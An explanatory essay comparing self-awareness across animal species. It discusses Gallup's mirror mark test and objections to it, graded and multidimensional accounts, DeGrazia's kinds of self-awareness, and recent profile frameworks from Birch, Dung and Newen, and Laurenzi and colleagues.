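# Comparing self-awareness across animal species on several dimensions

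## Why use several dimensions to compare self-awareness?

Self-awareness, the capacity to register or represent oneself, covers very different abilities. An animal that judges whether its body will fit through a gap registers something about itself, and so does a person who wonders whether she has been a good friend. The entry on self-consciousness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists several sources of information that can only be about oneself: introspection, perception of where one is relative to other things, mental maps of one's own position, memories of one's own life, and the felt state of one's body. An animal might have some of these sources and lack others.

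Comparative psychologists, who study how minds differ between species, have for half a century studied self-awareness mainly through one experiment with a mirror. Many of them now want to treat self-awareness as several capacities, each of which a species may have to a different degree. They want this partly because of what the mirror experiment measures, and partly because things that vary in more than one way are hard to rank.

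### Self-awareness, consciousness and intelligence

*Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) defines a conscious being as one that has subjective experiences of the world and of its own body. Having these experiences does not require much awareness of oneself as the one who has them. A dog with a burnt paw may feel pain without representing itself as the animal in pain. In *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), the psychologist Gordon Gallup similarly distinguished having an experience from being aware of having it. Birch and colleagues treat self-awareness as one of five ways in which consciousness varies between species, along with others such as the richness of perception and of feeling. On their scheme, an animal could have vivid experiences and only a slight sense of self.

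Evidence for self-awareness in the broad sense is not automatically evidence for consciousness. In *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, Khvatov (2026) counts an animal's use of its own size or weight to guide its movements as a basic form of self-representation, without requiring conscious knowledge. In *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals*, Laurenzi, Raffone and colleagues (2025) argue that the self deserves study in its own right, because theories of animal consciousness tend to treat it as a by-product.

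Intelligence, roughly the ability to learn and solve problems, is also distinct from self-awareness. Gallup at first linked the two, writing in 1970 that recognising one's reflection seemed to need "a rather advanced form of intellect". His own comparison of monkeys with great apes makes that link hard to maintain. He pointed out that the two groups seldom differ much in learning ability. Monkeys can learn to use a mirror to find food, turning away from the glass to reach the real thing, but they still fail to recognise themselves in it. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito add in *The Mirror Test* that experiments with tool-using macaques and capuchins found no relationship between tool use and self-recognition.

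### The mark test

Gallup published his mirror experiment, now known as the mark test, in 1970. He caged four young, wild-born chimpanzees separately, each in an otherwise empty room, and gave them a full-length mirror for ten days. At first the chimpanzees treated the reflection as a stranger, bobbing, calling and threatening it. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see, pick food from between their teeth and make faces. Gallup took this as self-recognition, but he expected his colleagues to distrust his impression, so he added a stricter check.

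He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, removed the mirror, and painted red dye on the ridge above one eye and the top half of the opposite ear. After the animal recovered, he counted how often it touched the marked spots with no mirror present. Then he brought the mirror back and counted again. Touches rose more than 25-fold. Some chimpanzees also looked at or smelled the fingers that had touched the dye.

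Most of the procedure is meant to rule out other explanations. The anaesthetic kept the chimpanzees from noticing the painting. Gallup had first tried the dye on his own skin to check that it had no smell or feel, and he chose places that a chimpanzee cannot see directly. The count without the mirror gave a baseline for ordinary face-touching. He also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and reacted to the reflection as if it were another chimpanzee, so the marked animals in the main group must have learned something during their ten days with the mirror.

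In 1994 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes offered a rival explanation that these controls had not ruled out. She suggested that the chimpanzees were still groggy during the baseline count and touched their faces more later because the drug was wearing off. If so, touching should have risen slowly all over the face. But Gallup and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment in which the chimpanzees' interest in the marks peaked as soon as the mirror appeared and then faded, and they mostly left the unmarked eyebrow and ear alone.

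Gallup put three species of macaque through the same procedure. After up to 21 days with a mirror, they showed no self-directed behaviour and no interest in the marks. He later gave a single macaque more than 2,400 hours of exposure over five months, with the same result. In the 1970 paper, he wrote, "We may have found a qualitative psychological difference among primates" (reprinted in *Extended Family*, a 2026 history of the test in the magazine Distillations).

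Gallup used this result to divide animals into two classes. He reasoned that an animal cannot work out whose reflection it sees unless it already has some sense of its own identity. Passing the test therefore showed that an animal had a self-concept, and repeated failure suggested that it had none. He also argued that self-awareness brings an understanding of other minds. For example, someone who knows what it is like to reach a door with full arms can guess what another person in that position wants. He therefore treated one behavior, touching a mark on the eyebrow, as evidence of several abilities, and expected species that failed the test to lack sympathy and intentional deception as well.

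Gallup was more cautious in his 1977 article than the researchers who later built on it. He conceded in a footnote that the gap between apes and monkeys might reflect a failure to detect an underlying continuum. In the main text, he allowed that animals may have different degrees of self-awareness and that mirror recognition may appear only above a high threshold.

### What a pass or a fail can show

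An animal can fail the mirror mark test for many reasons besides lacking a self-concept. It must see well enough, and rely on sight enough, for a reflection to matter to it. Dogs, for example, take little interest in mirrors but are very interested in smells. The animal also needs a body that can act on the mark. De Waal (2019), in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, observes that the most convincing passes come from animals that can probe or preen themselves, and that taking the results literally would restrict the self-concept to species with hands, trunks or flexible necks.

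The animal must also care about the mark. Elephants cover themselves in mud and may see no reason to investigate a dab of paint. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, responds to some marks but not others. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, report that 37 of 38 wrasse with a brown, parasite-like mark on the throat scraped it after looking in a mirror. None did when the mark was blue or green but the same size and in the same place (five fish for each colour). They conclude that the fish recognise themselves, but that a meaningless mark fails to reveal it. Gallup and the dolphin researcher Diana Reiss saw the earlier fish results as weak evidence because wrasse react instinctively to parasites, so a brown mark makes the test too easy to pass, according to Quanta Magazine's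 *A ‘Self-Aware’ Fish Raises Doubts About a Cognitive Test* (2018). On either view, the result depended on the colour of the mark, which has nothing to do with how much a fish knows about itself.

Gallup and colleagues answer some of these objections. Monkeys that ignore a mark on the face are not indifferent to marks in general, because they touch one on the wrist or belly, which they can see without a mirror. Aversion to eye contact doesn't explain their failures either, since monkeys still don't start inspecting themselves when two mirrors are angled so that they can't meet the reflection's gaze. These are good replies for the species tested with such controls, but they don't help with an animal that relies mainly on smell, or with the variation within species that pass. Kohda and colleagues report that only 30 to 40 per cent of individuals pass in great apes, elephants and magpies, yet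 few people would conclude that the chimpanzees that fail lack a self and those that pass have one.

Passing the mark test also shows less than it seems to. The animal has connected the body in the mirror with its own, but the test alone cannot show whether it did so by matching the movements it sees to the movements it feels or by using a mental picture of its own face. Morin (2023) argues in *Self-awareness in fish?* that even if the wrasse do use an image of their own face, this is one tiny aspect of awareness of one's inner life and reveals nothing about the others. For example, an animal could know its own face without knowing whether it remembers where it left its food.

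The best argument that passing the mirror test may mark the arrival of a general self-concept comes from children, but it is inconclusive. Children usually recognise themselves between 18 and 24 months, and Gallup and colleagues note that embarrassment, personal pronouns and memories of one's own life appear only afterwards. However, a great deal changes in a child's second year, and two abilities can appear close together because both depend on age. Gallup and colleagues raise this problem about a reported link between self-recognition and children's understanding that hidden objects still exist. The sequence in toddlers also cannot show that the same abilities occur together in elephants or crows.

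### All-or-nothing, one scale, or several dimensions

Gallup divides species into those that have self-awareness and those that do not. De Waal calls this the "Big Bang" theory and finds it implausible on evolutionary grounds, since complex capacities usually develop in small steps from simpler ones. He prefers a graded scale on which no animal scores zero. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will carry its weight, which is a kind of self-knowledge. Mirror experiments also show intermediate cases. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but in an experiment by de Waal and his colleagues, females made about 38 times more eye contact with their reflection than with an unfamiliar monkey. They did not take the reflection for a stranger, even though they did not recognise themselves.

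A graded scale avoids a sharp divide between apes and monkeys, but it still puts every species on one line, so it can't show the separate respects in which species differ. Two invented animals illustrate the problem. Species A is a heavy climber that knows its own size and weight precisely but remembers little of its past. Species B hoards food and remembers what it hid, where and when, but has a poor sense of its own body. In this example, researchers can score both species from 0 to 3.

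| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of its own body | 3 | 1 |
| Memory of its own past | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |

The sum makes the two species look identical, although they differ on both rows. Weighting the rows does not help. If the body gets a weight of *w* and memory a weight of 1 − *w*, species A scores 1 + 2*w* and species B scores 3 − 2*w*. A ranks higher if *w* is above one half, and B ranks higher if it is below. We cannot determine what *w* should be by observing either animal, so the ranking reflects the choice of weights. This problem arises because A scores higher on the body and B scores higher on memory. If A had matched or beaten B on both rows, it would have scored at least as high as B under any positive weights, and a single scale would have been less misleading.

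Birch and colleagues make the same case about consciousness. They write that asking whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense", because any single scale would neglect important kinds of variation. They treat awareness of oneself as a single graded dimension, one of five. But the same reasoning applies within self-awareness if its parts can vary independently, as they do in the invented species.

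### Dimension, profile and dissociation

A *dimension* is one respect in which self-awareness can vary. Any two dimensions must be conceptually distinct, rather than the same thing described in two ways. One way to check is to ask whether an animal could, without contradiction, be high on one and low on the other. Birch and colleagues apply this test to awareness of oneself and the integration of experience over time. An animal could conceivably have experience that flows continuously without being aware of itself as the subject of that experience, or be aware of itself as the subject of disconnected moments.

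A *profile*, such as each of the two columns above the sum in the table, describes where a species stands on each dimension, without a total score. A *dissociation* occurs when one capacity is present and another absent, or when the two vary independently. Vanhooland, Mager and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas*, found a likely example in a Dutch zoo. They gave 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas hand-held mirrors and a body-as-obstacle task, which an animal can solve only by moving its own body out of the way. Some chimpanzees but no gorillas showed signs of recognising themselves. The two species did equally well on the obstacle task, and an individual's performance on one task did not predict its performance on the other. This missing correlation is at most suggestive of independent abilities, because the sample was small and animals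 can easily fail the mirror task even if they recognise themselves. Still, a mirror test alone would have ranked the gorillas below the chimpanzees and missed their equal performance on the obstacle task.

Dimensions of self-awareness can be conceptually distinct and still have evolved together. Height and weight are different things, but taller people tend to be heavier. These dimensions could likewise rise and fall together across hundreds of species, with exceptions in a few pairs where each species ranks higher on a different dimension. Birch and colleagues would find such a correlation interesting and compatible with their framework. They suggest that richer integration over time might help a species evolve a higher grade of self-consciousness.

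Researchers who expect the parts of self-awareness to be linked disagree about how. Gallup held that an animal able to recognise itself should also be able to reason about other minds. Kohda and colleagues propose that an animal needs a mental representation of itself to understand other minds, mentally revisit the past and monitor its own knowledge, but that having one doesn't guarantee any of these abilities. A species that recognised itself but showed no grasp of what others think would count against Gallup's view, but would be unsurprising if Kohda and colleagues are right.

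## What kinds of self-awareness have been distinguished in animals?

Biologists and philosophers have divided self-awareness in several ways. Some rank animals by how self-aware they are, while others, especially the philosopher David DeGrazia, distinguish kinds of self-awareness.

### Degrees of self-awareness

In *Consciousness and Self in Animals*, the biologist Marc Bekoff asks what a sense of self is good for, rather than whether animals have one. Bekoff and Sherman (2004), in *Reflections on animal selves*, argue that species differ in their degree of "self-cognizance" because their social structures and life histories (the timing of growth, breeding and death) have made different demands on their minds over evolutionary time. They place each organism on a continuum of social complexity and conscious involvement. On this account, animals with many changing relationships should have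 more self-cognizance than animals that meet only to mate.

Bekoff, in *Do Animals Know Who they Are?*, describes a lower and a higher sense of self. An animal with "body-ness" or "mine-ness" registers that something is happening to this body, or that this is its tail, its bone or its territory. It need not connect the body with a "me". "I-ness" also includes knowing who one is, as people know themselves by name. Bekoff leaves open whether any wild animal has I-ness, and thinks that body-ness is enough for most animals' social activities. This last claim fits poorly with a continuum of social complexity, because if a wolf needs only a sense of its body to live in a pack, then pack life is weak evidence of anything richer.

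The mirror test offers rough evidence that group living may favour self-recognition. Lei (2023), in *Sociality and self-awareness in animals*, reviewed studies of more than 30 species and found that only social animals had passed consistently. Three solitary species (giant pandas, sun bears and octopuses) had failed. That is a very small sample, and a mirror may not suit octopuses, which also rely on touch and chemical senses. Orangutans don't fit this pattern neatly, since they pass consistently although adult males live largely alone. Lei suggests that males develop self-recognition during a sociable youth and keep it, but nobody has yet shown this. Many social animals also fail the test, including macaques, sea lions and African grey parrots (Browning and Veit, 2025, *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*).

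De Waal's graded scale of self-awareness draws on a wider range of behaviour, including how animals deal with mirrors. A robin may repeatedly attack its reflection in a window. Cats and dogs soon learn to ignore theirs. Monkeys that use a mirror as a tool rank higher, and great apes rank highest. Some differences are only physiological. For example, a macaque's heart rate rises when it meets a stranger but drops straight away when it meets its reflection.

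An animal's level can also change with the conditions. Macaques that ignore a dab of paint will use a mirror to groom around a head implant, which they can presumably feel as well as see. De Waal thinks the added sensation brings them closer to self-recognition. He suspects something similar happened with the cleaner wrasse, because the injected marks may have irritated the fish. The experimenters also injected colourless marks as a control, and these did not make the fish scrape themselves. But de Waal points out that this control doesn't rule out an effect of feeling and seeing the mark together.

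De Waal compares self-awareness to an onion that grows layer by layer, a model that developmental psychologists first proposed for children. But his examples don't obviously form one set of layers. Besides mirrors, he mentions a monkey judging its chances in a fight, a macaque distinguishing a cursor it controls from one that moves by itself, and a dog sniffing its own altered urine. He asks for a much larger set of tests, including non-visual ones. These might well place the same species at different levels on different tests, since a dog, for example, could do badly with mirrors and very well with scent.

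Lage, Wolmarans and Mograbi (2022), in *An evolutionary view of self-awareness*, divide self-awareness into components that each have levels. They hold that it developed gradually, and they propose alternative models of how it emerged as different species evolved. They take its recurrence across species as a sign that it brings important advantages.

Self-awareness in many species is much better evidence that it is advantageous if it evolved separately in several lineages than if those species inherited it from a common ancestor. *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish* (Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Big Bang" hypothesis that true self-awareness evolved only once, in the common ancestor of the great apes. If so, the apparent passes by dolphins and magpies in mirror tests must have some other explanation. Kohda and colleagues raise the possibility that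 distantly related species inherited self-awareness from an early ancestor, and that many failures in mirror tests are false negatives. A hundred self-aware species might then reflect a single origin. If self-awareness has several components, they could also have evolved in different ways. For example, registering one's own movements could be very old and widely inherited, while recognising one's own face evolved several times.

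### DeGrazia's kinds

DeGrazia's *Self-awareness in animals* (2009) distinguishes bodily, social and introspective self-awareness. His later chapter, *Animal Self-Awareness*, adds narrative identity and renames the bodily kind "bodily agential self-awareness" to stress that it includes a sense of being able to act. He holds that a first-person sentence can express any self-awareness, even that of an animal without language.

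| Kind | An example in words | Animals DeGrazia credits with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily agential | This foot is part of me and I can move it | Reptiles, birds, mammals and octopuses; possibly some fish and insects |
| Social | He is stronger than I am, but we are allies | Many mammals, including dogs, wolves, vervet monkeys, chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants; perhaps some birds |
| Introspective | I am not sure which answer is right | Monkeys, dolphins and great apes on direct evidence; probably many others |
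| Narrative | I grew up here and want to learn Italian | Possibly great apes and cetaceans (whales and dolphins), with elephants not far behind |

DeGrazia explains bodily self-awareness by imagining a creature that lacks it. The creature senses that it needs food, smells some and automatically moves towards it. It also drinks and pulls away from harmful contact automatically, and may even feel hunger and pain. But it has no sense of itself as a distinct thing that persists through time, has a place on a mental map and can act on the world. DeGrazia suggests that a human infant begins to acquire this sense when she finds that touching her foot produces a feeling in both hand and foot, while touching a plastic block produces one only in her hand.

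DeGrazia credits reptiles, birds and mammals with this kind of self-awareness partly because they pursue goals. A dog that runs through the house to fetch a bone from the yard wants the bone, remembers where it is, and recognises that it can go and get it. DeGrazia also draws on a theory by Michel Cabanac and colleagues that consciousness first evolved in the early amniotes, the group made up of reptiles, birds and mammals. According to the theory, as life on land demanded more and more responses, it became more efficient for these animals to weigh all their options together than to add further automatic responses. A snake that weighs its options this way can put up with some pain to reach the only food nearby. Frogs, which are amphibians and not amniotes, may lack this ability to weigh everything together. After surgical rewiring, a frog confused left and right when it snapped at prey but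 not when it walked around obstacles. DeGrazia acknowledges that this evidence comes from only one experiment.

DeGrazia argues that social self-awareness best explains how animals behave in groups. Vervet monkeys know who is related to whom and who outranks whom. He infers that a group member must also understand its own position and what others expect of it, such as helping an ally in a fight. He excludes ants and bees if they are not conscious, since they would then have no awareness of any kind.

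Complex social behaviour is weaker evidence of self-awareness than it looks. A monkey could get by with a separate habit for each companion, such as giving way to one, threatening another and helping a third that grooms it. It could also know how two other monkeys rank against each other without representing itself. Stronger evidence would be a monkey that loses to a rival, watches a newcomer defeat that rival, and then defers to the newcomer without having fought it. Such a monkey would at least seem to be placing itself in the same ranking as the others.

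DeGrazia gives a conceptual and an experimental argument for introspective awareness in animals. The conceptual argument is about memory and intention. He says that a gorilla's memory of a beating is useless unless the gorilla recognises it as a memory, and that an intention makes no sense unless the animal recognises it as an intention. Since some rodents and birds seem to remember past events and plan ahead, they too would have some introspective awareness. But the experiments on these animals show episodic-like memory, which means that the animals remember what happened, where and when, but there is no evidence that they consciously recollect it. DeGrazia's argument requires conscious recollection, and he allows that a bird might know where it left food without recalling leaving it there. It is also unclear whether a conscious memory must be recognised as a memory to be useful, since the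 image of the beating could help the gorilla just by making it avoid its attacker.

DeGrazia's experimental argument is stronger. Monkeys have learned to skip difficult trials, which suggests that they notice their own uncertainty, and he cites similar results from a dolphin and from great apes. He also mentions Koko, a gorilla who had learned signs and reportedly signed "RED MAD GORILLA" when angry. Such anecdotes depend heavily on how people interpreted the signs.

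Narrative identity is the sense of one's life as something like a story, with detailed memories, relationships, values and plans. DeGrazia thinks children begin to acquire it at three or four, around the time they become competent with language, so he looks first at apes that have learned some language. Chantek, an orangutan, used more than 150 signs and asked to look for a favourite cat that was out of sight. DeGrazia finds Chantek, Koko and the bonobo Kanzi "fairly promising candidates". For apes and cetaceans without such training, he reasons from their long relationships, alliances and apparent scheming, but admits this is speculation.

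### Do the other kinds depend on the bodily kind?

DeGrazia claims that social and introspective self-awareness presuppose bodily self-awareness. On Kaiser's reconstruction of the argument from DeGrazia's 2009 chapter, in *Taking Bodily Self-Awareness in Animals Seriously*, higher types of self-awareness presuppose more basic ones, and bodily self-awareness is the most basic, so the social and introspective types presuppose it.

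Set out like this, the argument depends almost entirely on the premise about higher types, which needs separate support for each type. For the social kind, DeGrazia argues that an animal can deliberately manage its relationships only if it is aware of its own agency. For the introspective kind, the later chapter suggests that a newborn may feel pain without being aware that she is feeling it, because she doesn't yet have a sense of herself as a distinct being that has feelings. DeGrazia thinks the newborn gets this sense by learning which body is hers.

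If DeGrazia is right that social and introspective self-awareness require the bodily kind, evidence for either is also indirect evidence for bodily self-awareness. Kaiser notes that DeGrazia uses findings on tool-making in chimpanzees, memory in scrub jays and uncertainty in monkeys this way. If each of the three kinds is either present or absent, there are eight combinations, and DeGrazia's claim rules out the three in which an animal has social or introspective self-awareness, or both, without the bodily kind. Laurenzi and colleagues, by contrast, treat the dimensions of self as interrelated but not hierarchical, so on their view only evidence could exclude these three combinations.

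It is hard to see how such evidence could count against DeGrazia's hierarchy, because the hierarchy depends on his claim that any intentional action requires bodily self-awareness. An animal shows social or introspective self-awareness by doing something, such as helping an ally or skipping a trial. If he is right about action, every animal that shows a higher kind through deliberate behaviour also has the bodily kind.

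### Does intentional action require self-awareness?

An animal can use information about itself without representing itself. Philosophers call such information self-specifying. When a dog sees a bone ahead and to the left, it sees where the bone is relative to its own body, but it doesn't need to represent itself as part of the scene. A lost visitor reading a street map, by contrast, may need a "you are here" dot.

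An animal that moves must distinguish the effects of its own movement from outside events. When it turns its head, for example, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and it must not react as if the world had moved. Birch and colleagues count this ability as part of a minimal grade of self-consciousness. Browning and Veit likewise connect it with the most basic bodily self-awareness, which they distinguish from explicitly recognising one's body as a distinct object.

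DeGrazia's imagined creature doesn't show that intentional action needs more than self-specifying information, because he compares only an animal that responds automatically with one that has a full model of itself in the world. An animal in between could weigh hunger against pain, take detours and pursue a remembered goal, all from its own point of view and without representing itself. The snake that endures pain for food and the dog might both be like this. DeGrazia also writes that bodily self-awareness is why an animal does not eat itself, but a reflex that stops a bite when it hurts would have the same effect.

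Better evidence would be behaviour that changes when the animal's body changes but its surroundings don't. For example, if a dog wearing a wide pack refuses a gap that it used to run through, its choice seems to depend on its own width as well as on the gap. Khvatov asks for roughly this kind of evidence, with controls for habit and for learning from earlier collisions.

Some philosophers would say that what DeGrazia calls bodily self-awareness is merely consciousness. Kaiser associates this objection with Lynne Rudder Baker and replies with an idea from phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. On this view, every experience is an experience *for* someone, and this "for-me-ness" is already a minimal self-consciousness. The reply may justify the term "self-awareness", but this minimal form can't help us compare conscious species, because all of them would have it.

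Others hold that self-awareness requires language. As Kaiser reconstructs their argument, self-awareness requires thoughts about an "I", such thoughts require a concept of oneself, and only a speaker who can use the word "I" has that concept. José Luis Bermúdez objects that this is circular, since nobody could master the word "I" without already being able to think about themselves. His objection shows that some sort of self-awareness comes before the word, but it doesn't show that a dog has it.

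DeGrazia's hierarchy therefore depends on what "bodily self-awareness" means. If using self-specifying information is enough, the higher kinds plausibly do presuppose it, but so does almost everything a mobile animal does. Browning and Veit doubt that animals that stay in one place, such as sea anemones, have bodily self-awareness in this sense, but this definition would still distinguish between few of the species that psychologists want to compare. If the term means representing one's body as one's own, it could distinguish between many more species, but intentional action is not enough to show that an animal has it.

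Gallup avoids this difficulty by defining self-awareness more narrowly, as the ability to become the object of one's own attention. *The Self Course*, a 2023 paper on teaching the psychology of the self, gives the example of a driver who is conscious of the road but not of herself as she changes lanes and stops at red lights. She becomes self-aware when she suddenly notices that she is speeding. DeGrazia would say she had bodily self-awareness even before that.

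Gallup's definition usefully avoids attributing self-awareness to nearly every animal that moves, but it doesn't make self-awareness a single capacity. An animal might attend to its own body, its place in the group or its own uncertainty, and the definition doesn't imply that an animal capable of one is capable of the others.

### Measures and conflicting evidence

DeGrazia describes kinds of self-awareness that researchers can look for, but he gives no procedure for deciding how much of each a species has. One of these kinds, bodily agential self-awareness, "typically includes" four things: a sense of body position and movement, sensations such as pain, awareness of one's location and persistence through time, and awareness that one can act. He doesn't say how to classify an animal with three of them, or how to compare it with an animal that has all four to a slight degree.

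Mixed results cause a similar problem, because a list of which animals have which kind of self-awareness has no place to record them. DeGrazia reports that rats failed to learn to skip difficult trials in one study and gave ambiguous results in another. He takes this as a sign that the monkeys were doing something more advanced, but an ambiguous result is weak evidence that rats lack the ability.

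Lei grades the evidence for mirror self-recognition as conclusive in chimpanzees and orangutans. It is strongly suggestive in bottlenose dolphins, bonobos and cleaner wrasse, because animals passed in at least two studies without training, and uncertain in species with a single positive study or disputed results. These grades are more informative than a list of passes, but counting studies is a crude measure. Both wrasse studies came from the same research group and used marks that resembled parasites. Magpies passed in one study and showed no sign of self-recognition in another, while gorillas failed in four and passed in two, after training. Lei ranks the wrasse above magpies and gorillas, although researchers have reason to doubt the evidence for all three.

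Asian elephants show why a single grade is not enough. In one study, one elephant touched the mark and two did not. An intermediate score for the species could mean that elephants in general have a limited ability to recognise themselves, or that some elephants can recognise themselves and others can't. It could also mean that all three recognised themselves but two didn't care about the mark, or researchers may have tested too few elephants to tell.

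## How do today's profile frameworks work, and where do they disagree?

Since 2020, several groups of researchers have proposed giving each species a profile instead of a grade. The most developed proposals differ first in what they describe. Birch and colleagues (and the philosophers Dung and Newen, in *Profiles of animal consciousness*, 2023) describe conscious experience, of which self-awareness is only one part. Laurenzi and colleagues describe the self. Khvatov describes how animals use information about themselves, whether or not they are conscious of it. So the same behaviour can count towards self-awareness in one framework and towards something else in another.

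### Self-awareness as part of consciousness

Birch and colleagues propose five dimensions: perceptual richness, evaluative richness, unity, temporality and selfhood. Perceptual richness is the detail with which an animal consciously perceives things. It has a separate value for each sense, since an elephant probably smells in more detail than a human but sees in less. Evaluative richness is how finely an animal feels things as good or bad. Unity is how far an animal's experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view. Birds lack anything like the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of a mammal's brain, so it is an open question whether a bird could house two conscious subjects. Temporality is how far experience is connected over time. It covers both the smooth flow of experience within a single second and remembering the past and imagining the future.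 Selfhood is conscious awareness of oneself as distinct from the outside world.

Birch's group divides selfhood into three grades. An animal with the lowest grade registers some experiences as coming from its own body and others as coming from the world. The middle grade is awareness of one's own body as a persisting object, which an animal plausibly needs to pass the mark test. The highest grade is awareness of oneself as the persisting subject of a stream of experiences, distinct from other subjects. The group links this grade to mindreading, the ability to work out what others perceive, want or believe. An animal with the highest grade would apply mindreading to its own mind, and there is very little evidence that any animal does this. The most relevant evidence the group cites is an experiment on experience projection, in which apes used their own experience of a barrier to predict what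 someone else could see.

They list three tests of selfhood: the mark test, body-as-obstacle tasks and experience projection. They call the highest grade a form of metacognition, but none of these tests measures whether an animal knows what it knows. Some monkeys skip trials when they are uncertain. DeGrazia treats this as direct evidence of introspection, but it has no obvious place in the profile.

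Memory belongs to temporality, so a jay that remembers what it hid, where and when would score higher on temporality but no higher on selfhood. The argument that the two dimensions are conceptually distinct works well for the lower grades of selfhood, because an animal could register the limits of its own body in each of many disconnected moments. It works less well for the highest grade, which by definition involves a *persisting* subject and a *stream* of experiences. An animal whose experience came in fragments could hardly be aware of itself in this way unless it somehow inferred that it had persisted through the gaps. If the definition of the highest grade includes persistence over time, part of any correlation between the two dimensions would come from the definition and would not be evidence about evolution.

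A single scale of three grades also leaves no room for an animal that does well on one test of bodily awareness and badly on another, as the gorillas at the Dutch zoo did. Birch and colleagues address this problem for perceptual richness by breaking visual richness down into how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it notices and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. If one species does better on all three, it has richer vision overall. If the three are poorly correlated, researchers can compare species on each one instead. The same rule would suit selfhood, although they do not apply it there. They present their dimensions as broad headings that later research may divide, and they describe their sample profiles of elephants, corvids (the crow family) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) as conjectures.

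Dung and Newen build on this framework but think it fails to separate whether a species is conscious at all (the distribution question) from what its experience is like (the quality question). Some tests help answer only one of these. For example, people seem to learn that a tone predicts a puff of air a second later only if they consciously notice the gap. An animal that learns this gives some evidence that it is conscious but little evidence of what its experience is like. An animal that can tell apart two very similar shades might do so unconsciously, but if we already know it is conscious, its performance shows how rich its vision is.

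Their "two-tier" account therefore uses the same tests twice, first to assess whether a species is conscious and then to describe its experience. For the first purpose, they divide the tests into strong and weak indicators. Clear results on one strong indicator are strong evidence of consciousness, and clear results on several are compelling. A weak indicator means little unless the animal shows it to a high degree and shows several others too. For the second purpose, they score each dimension from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong).

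They use ten dimensions. Four concern experience of the world: perceptual richness, evaluative richness, the intensity of good and bad feelings, and the unity of the world as the animal experiences it. Three are ways of processing information that they associate with consciousness: reasoning, learning and abstraction. The other three concern the self.

| Self-related dimension | What varies | Suggested tests |
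|---|---|---|
| Unity of the self | Whether the animal experiences itself as one thing at a given moment, and as the same thing over time | At a moment: bodily awareness, mark test. Over time: memory of its own past, planning |
| Agency | Whether its actions feel like something it starts or controls | Holding back a response, waiting for a better reward |
| Ownership | Whether parts of its body feel like its own | Telling its body from its surroundings, the rubber-hand illusion |

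In the rubber-hand illusion, a person watches someone stroke a rubber hand while feeling matching strokes on their own hidden hand, and begins to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. Mice are susceptible to a version with a rubber tail.

This arrangement includes memory of one's own past in the self, which Birch's group did not do. It also moves mindreading and metacognition from the self to reasoning, along with tool use. Dung and Newen credit rats with both episodic memory and the ability to monitor their own uncertainty. Episodic memory contributes to rodents' score of 2 for the unity of the self over time, but monitoring uncertainty counts only toward their reasoning score.

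The tests of agency are the weakest part of this scheme. An animal that waits for a better reward shows self-control, but it could do so without feeling that it is the one acting, and an impulsive animal could have that feeling and still fail to wait. A better test, which Dung and Newen suggest for future research, is whether animals respond emotionally in different ways to changes they caused and changes they did not.

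Dung and Newen also count all three self-related dimensions as strong indicators of consciousness. This is a bold choice for episodic-like memory, since tests of it do not show conscious recollection. They accept that no experiment on humans shows that this kind of memory requires consciousness. But they argue that the brain areas that support episodic memory in humans exist in other animals and overlap heavily with those for imagining future actions, and they think that anticipating the future needs some conscious simulation. However, the tests are meant to determine, among other things, whether animals simulate the future consciously. Birch and colleagues are more careful. They say we need more evidence that remembering and planning in animals involve conscious simulation, and suggest checking whether an animal takes as long to rehearse an action mentally as to perform it.

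### The self as a pattern

Laurenzi and colleagues start from a theory of the human self. In *A Pattern Theory of Self*, Gallagher (2013) noted that philosophers had described dozens of selves, including the ecological, narrative and social self, and argued that we need not choose between them. He treated them as aspects of a pattern, and held that a self is a sufficient pattern of such aspects rather than something separate that has them.

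He took the logic from a theory of emotion that Albert Newen and others were developing. On that theory, a set of features is *minimally sufficient* for an emotion if the features are enough for it together but would not be if any one were removed. A feature helps constitute the emotion if it belongs to at least one such set. Suppose bodily and affective aspects were minimally sufficient for a self, and social and narrative aspects were too. All four would then help constitute selves, but none would be necessary, because a self could have either pair without the other.

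Gallagher listed eight aspects. Laurenzi's group, which includes Gallagher, lists nine because it merges two of the original aspects into one and adds reflective and normative elements.

| Element | What it covers | Examples from animals |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Distinguishing oneself from everything else | Animals with even the simplest nervous systems |
| Minimal experiential | A first-person perspective, with a sense of owning one's body and controlling one's actions | Widespread |
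| Affective | Emotion, mood and temperament | Ants in states that pheromones induce |
| Intersubjective | Attunement to others and awareness of how they see one | Rats that free trapped cage-mates |
| Psychological and cognitive | Self-recognition, a concept of oneself, continuity through memory | Dolphins with mirrors, orangutans that plan tool use hours ahead |
| Reflective | Regulating one's own actions and desires | Apes that deceive others, crows that modify tools |
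| Narrative | A sense of oneself across time, built from stories | Elephants that revisit places tied to important events |
| Ecological | Belongings, tools and surroundings | Hermit crabs with shells, chimpanzees with tools |
| Normative | Roles and norms that come from family and culture | Meerkats that help raise others' young |

They give this pattern three properties. *Gradedness* means that each element can be stronger or weaker and can have more or less weight in the whole. Chimpanzees, for example, have highly developed intersubjective elements. Octopuses may have few of these but a strong ecological element, since they use tools and rearrange their surroundings. *Non-hierarchical multidimensionality* means that, unlike in DeGrazia's hierarchy, no element is the foundation for the rest, although one may matter more in a particular case. *Flexible adaptivity* means that the pattern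 changes with circumstances. A chimpanzee raised alone may develop weaker intersubjective capacities than one raised in a group. This last property makes it harder to give a species a single profile, because a profile of isolated laboratory chimpanzees could differ from one of wild chimpanzees.

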